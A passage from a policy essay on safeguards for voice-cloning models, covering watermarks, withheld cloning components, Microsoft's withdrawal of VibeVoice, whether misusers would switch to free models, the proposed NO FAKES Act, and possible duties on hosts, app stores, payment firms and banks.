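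Investigators can still use a watermark that is on by default to detect clips made by people who don't know about it, but they learn little else from it. The detector described on Resemble AI's *chatterbox turbo* page returns 1 for a marked clip and 0 for an unmarked one. A 1 indicates that someone used Chatterbox or a model built on it, but doesn't identify the person. ElevenLabs, by contrast, says it can trace a clip to an account.

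### What developers hold back

Saygili and colleagues have not released the weights of Alania-2, their commercial Turkish model, so customers cannot remove its checks. This protects the public less than it might, because Alania-2 was trained mostly on speech generated by VoxCPM2, a larger model that anyone can download and use to clone voices in Turkish. The company did release a tiny model that has one invented voice and cannot clone others. It reads Turkish sentences as intelligibly as the best systems they tested, so developers can share good speech software without sharing a cloning tool.

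The downloadable version of Mistral's Voxtral includes 20 preset voices, according to the company's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, but lacks the component that converts a recording into a form the model can use. vLLM's guide to running the model, also titled *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, warns that any attempt to clone a voice therefore fails. A skilled team might train a replacement component, but users can't enable cloning by switching off a check. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reports that custom voices are available only through Mistral's platform, so the company had a commercial reason to leave the component out, apart from any safety concerns.

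Ahmed and colleagues released all of BanglaBox, a version of Chatterbox, and kept Resemble AI's watermark in the software that runs it. They obtained written consent from the people they recorded, for research only, but published the recordings under a license that permits commercial use, and the model under the MIT license. The release dropped the speakers' conditions, just as releasing a model for download removes a provider's checks on its customers.

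Other developers rely on advice. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) urges anyone who builds a product on that model to consider watermarks and consent checks. The developer beyoru asks users of *Qwen3 TTS 12Hz 1.7B Vi*, a Vietnamese version of Alibaba's model, to get the speaker's consent. On its model page, Resemble AI asks people not to "do bad things" with Chatterbox. These requests give speakers little protection.

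### Microsoft's attempt to withdraw VibeVoice

On August 25, 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, which could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers and clone each voice from a clip. Eleven days later the company announced that people had used it in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not describe the misuse. At first Microsoft (2025) disabled the whole project page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". In the current notice in *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft mentions only removing the code for the speech generator.

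By then it was too late to recall the model, because someone had uploaded a full copy of the largest version on September 4, as the MIT license allowed. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* now offers that copy and the code Microsoft deleted, which other developers had also saved. In August 2026 the 7B version of VibeVoice was available on Hugging Face in a format that works with standard software, and Microsoft's page for a smaller version, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, was still online.

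AEmotion Studio also repeats Microsoft's list of safeguards, including a watermark, a spoken disclaimer and a log of requests, and describes them all as built into the weights. The log cannot be, because weights are a file of numbers and do not send records to Microsoft. Logging works only where Microsoft's own software or servers handle the request.

The withdrawal probably made VibeVoice harder to find for a while, but nobody has published figures on misuse before and after it. It more clearly affected what Microsoft did next. The real-time model the company released that December has only preset voices, and Microsoft withheld the component that would let users add their own. Withholding a component before release worked better than trying to withdraw a model that people had already copied.

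### Who would switch to another tool

Opponents of a screening duty argue that it would only move misuse elsewhere. Resemble AI advertises that Chatterbox will be running "in under a minute" with no sign-up, and a fraudster who uses it leaves no account behind. Supporters answer that every extra step loses some people, and that those who stay with a commercial service leave a trail. The two sides may be describing different kinds of misuser:

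- **Impulsive misusers** want to embarrass a classmate or get back at a boss. They have little technical skill, and their anger may pass.
- **Organized fraud groups** earn money from every victim. They can pay a technician once and use the setup for thousands of calls.
- **Well-funded actors**, such as intelligence services, could train a model of their own.

Impulsive misusers would give up most readily, but they don't necessarily have to install anything. In August, Hugging Face listed 79 small web applications that used the smaller Qwen model. The cloud company Replicate also runs Microsoft's model for customers at about $0.10 per use, according to its *VibeVoice* page. Misusers who want to switch may only need to find another website. Lawmakers can still regulate that website, because anyone who runs a free model for the public is a provider too.

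The mix of misusers affects whether a check is worthwhile. The earlier invented example assumed a single average loss of $15,000 and a check costing $0.50 per clone, which paid for itself if fewer than about 63 percent of blocked misusers switched tools. Suppose instead that 100 blocked misusers differ as follows, again using invented numbers.

| Group | Blocked misusers | Average loss each would cause | Share who switch | Losses that still happen |
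|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | 60 | $1,000 | 20% | $12,000 |
| Organized fraud | 35 | $24,000 | 80% | $672,000 |
| Well-funded | 5 | $120,000 | 100% | $600,000 |
| Total | 100 | $15,000 | 45% | $1,284,000 |

The check costs $0.50 per clone but prevents about $0.19 of loss, because the 45 percent of misusers who switch cause 86 percent of the $1.5 million in losses. An estimate of displacement that counted misusers but ignored how much damage each one does would wrongly make the check seem justified.

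The calculation leaves out harm that is hard to value in money, such as when a forged recording ruins a school principal's reputation. People acting on impulse probably cause much of that harm, and they are the ones a consent check is most likely to stop. A duty to check consent is therefore easier to defend as a way to protect people whose voices are cloned than as a way to prevent fraud.

Screening could also make some offenders harder to trace by pushing them to free models they can run at home. When New Hampshire voters got the fake Biden call, ElevenLabs had an account to suspend. If its checks had turned away Paul Carpenter, the magician who made the clip, and he had used a free model at home, forensic analysts could at best have identified the model. The telephone records would still have led to Steve Kramer, who ordered the calls, but a clip posted online has no such records. Providers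 therefore have reason to keep good logs on low-risk customers as well as to turn people away.

### What happened after other shutdowns

The known cloning cases cannot show how many misusers would switch to downloadable models, because clones made at home are harder to trace than those made with a company's tool. Better evidence would come from cases where a tool became unavailable while researchers were counting its misuse.

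Researchers have studied what happens when authorities shut down "booters", websites that let unskilled customers pay to knock other sites offline. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) found that attacks fell for about ten weeks after American authorities seized 15 such sites in December 2018. Attacks on British targets also stopped growing while British police ran search advertisements warning that buying attacks was illegal. Many customers apparently did not switch to another booter at once. Booter customers resemble impulsive users of cloning services, but a booter is harder to replace with a free download because it needs a network of machines to send the traffic.

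Image models provide a less encouraging example. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing them, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded about 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. This shows that the models were still available, but not how many people kept using them. MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 because a service provider withdrew. Nobody appears to have measured whether people made fewer sexual deepfakes afterwards.

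Cloning providers could produce better evidence if each introduced a consent check on a different date. Forensic firms could then test a steady sample of reported clips to see whether clips from each newly screened service became rarer and clips from free models became more common by the same amount. Without such a comparison, any estimate of how much misuse moves to free models is a guess.

### Could publishing weights break the NO FAKES Act?

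The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would prohibit products aimed at specifically identified people. A general cloning model that anyone can download would probably fall outside the prohibition under all three of the Act's tests, as a general online service would, because it copies whatever voice the user supplies. None of the tests depends on whether the company charges for the model or keeps control of it.

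Someone could train a small add-on, like those that Saygili and colleagues use for professional clones, to reproduce one singer's voice without permission, and then share it as a file. An add-on named after the singer would be "primarily designed" to imitate a specifically identified individual. Anyone who made and published it knowing it was unlawful could owe at least $5,000. A hosting site that kept offering it after learning what it was might also be liable.

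The developer of the general model would keep its safe harbor if someone else built that add-on, but could lose it by promoting the model with unauthorized clones of named celebrities, since the bill covers marketing. The bill would therefore discourage some demonstrations and add-ons but leave the release of general weights lawful. The effect of Tennessee's ELVIS Act is less certain because courts have not yet applied its tool clause to general tools.

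A ban on publishing cloning weights would go much further. It would also restrict researchers, and developers of models like BanglaBox for languages that large companies serve poorly. Copies already online would remain, as they did after Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice, and developers abroad would not have to obey the ban. Alibaba, for example, publishes Qwen3-TTS on Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope, its own site in China.

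### Duties on hosts, payment firms and banks

Lawmakers could place duties on the companies that distribute models, run them, or deal with how offenders use the audio. Most of these duties would stop being effective once an offender had a copy of the model on their own computer.

| Company | Possible duty | If the misuser runs a model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Model hosting site | Remove models of named people; add consent checks to public demonstrations | No effect once he has a copy |
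| App store | Reject cloning apps that do not check consent | No effect |
| Cloud host | Check consent when it offers a known cloning model | No effect |
| Payment firm | Stop serving sites that ignore consent rules | No effect |
| Telephone carrier | Identify callers and trace calls | Still works |
| Bank | Delay or refund suspicious payments | Still works |

Hosting sites can ask for some information before a download. For example, one of Resemble AI's pages on Hugging Face requires visitors to share their contact details, which is no stronger a check than an email sign-up at a cloning service. At $2 each, full identity checks for one month's downloads of the smaller Qwen model would cost about $1.1 million, although one person or machine may account for many downloads.

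A consent check on the web demonstrations would be more practical. The model runs on the host's computers, so visitors cannot remove the check. Hugging Face has already written such a check, and the host could require it by default for any application that clones voices. This would mostly affect impulsive misusers, for whom a website is the easiest alternative to a commercial service.

A cloud company that rents out a bare server may not know what software a customer runs on it, but one that offers a ready-made cloning model, as Replicate does, knows much more and can set conditions on its use. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* for its hosted AI services, for example, requires customers to take steps to detect fraudulent accounts and to disclose that a voice is synthetic. The MIT license on the downloadable weights of Microsoft's VibeVoice has no such terms.

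App stores could refuse apps like PlayKit, which let a journalist clone a voice before she started a trial. Payment firms have even more power over a business that needs card payments, as Civitai found, but none over a free download. App stores and payment firms would also be enforcing a rule with little outside review.

Telephone carriers and banks are better placed than cloning services to stop fraud because they handle the call and the money, whichever tool made the voice. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers tricked into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The victim does not have to prove that the voice was synthetic or find out who cloned it. Sharing the loss gives both banks a reason to question sudden payments to new accounts, though they will also question some legitimate ones.

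Refunds on transfers would not have helped Sharon Brightwell, who handed $15,000 in cash to a courier, although a bank could still ask questions about a large withdrawal. Refunds would not help the nurse whose confession was faked either. Only a check before cloning or quick removal afterwards protects a speaker like her.
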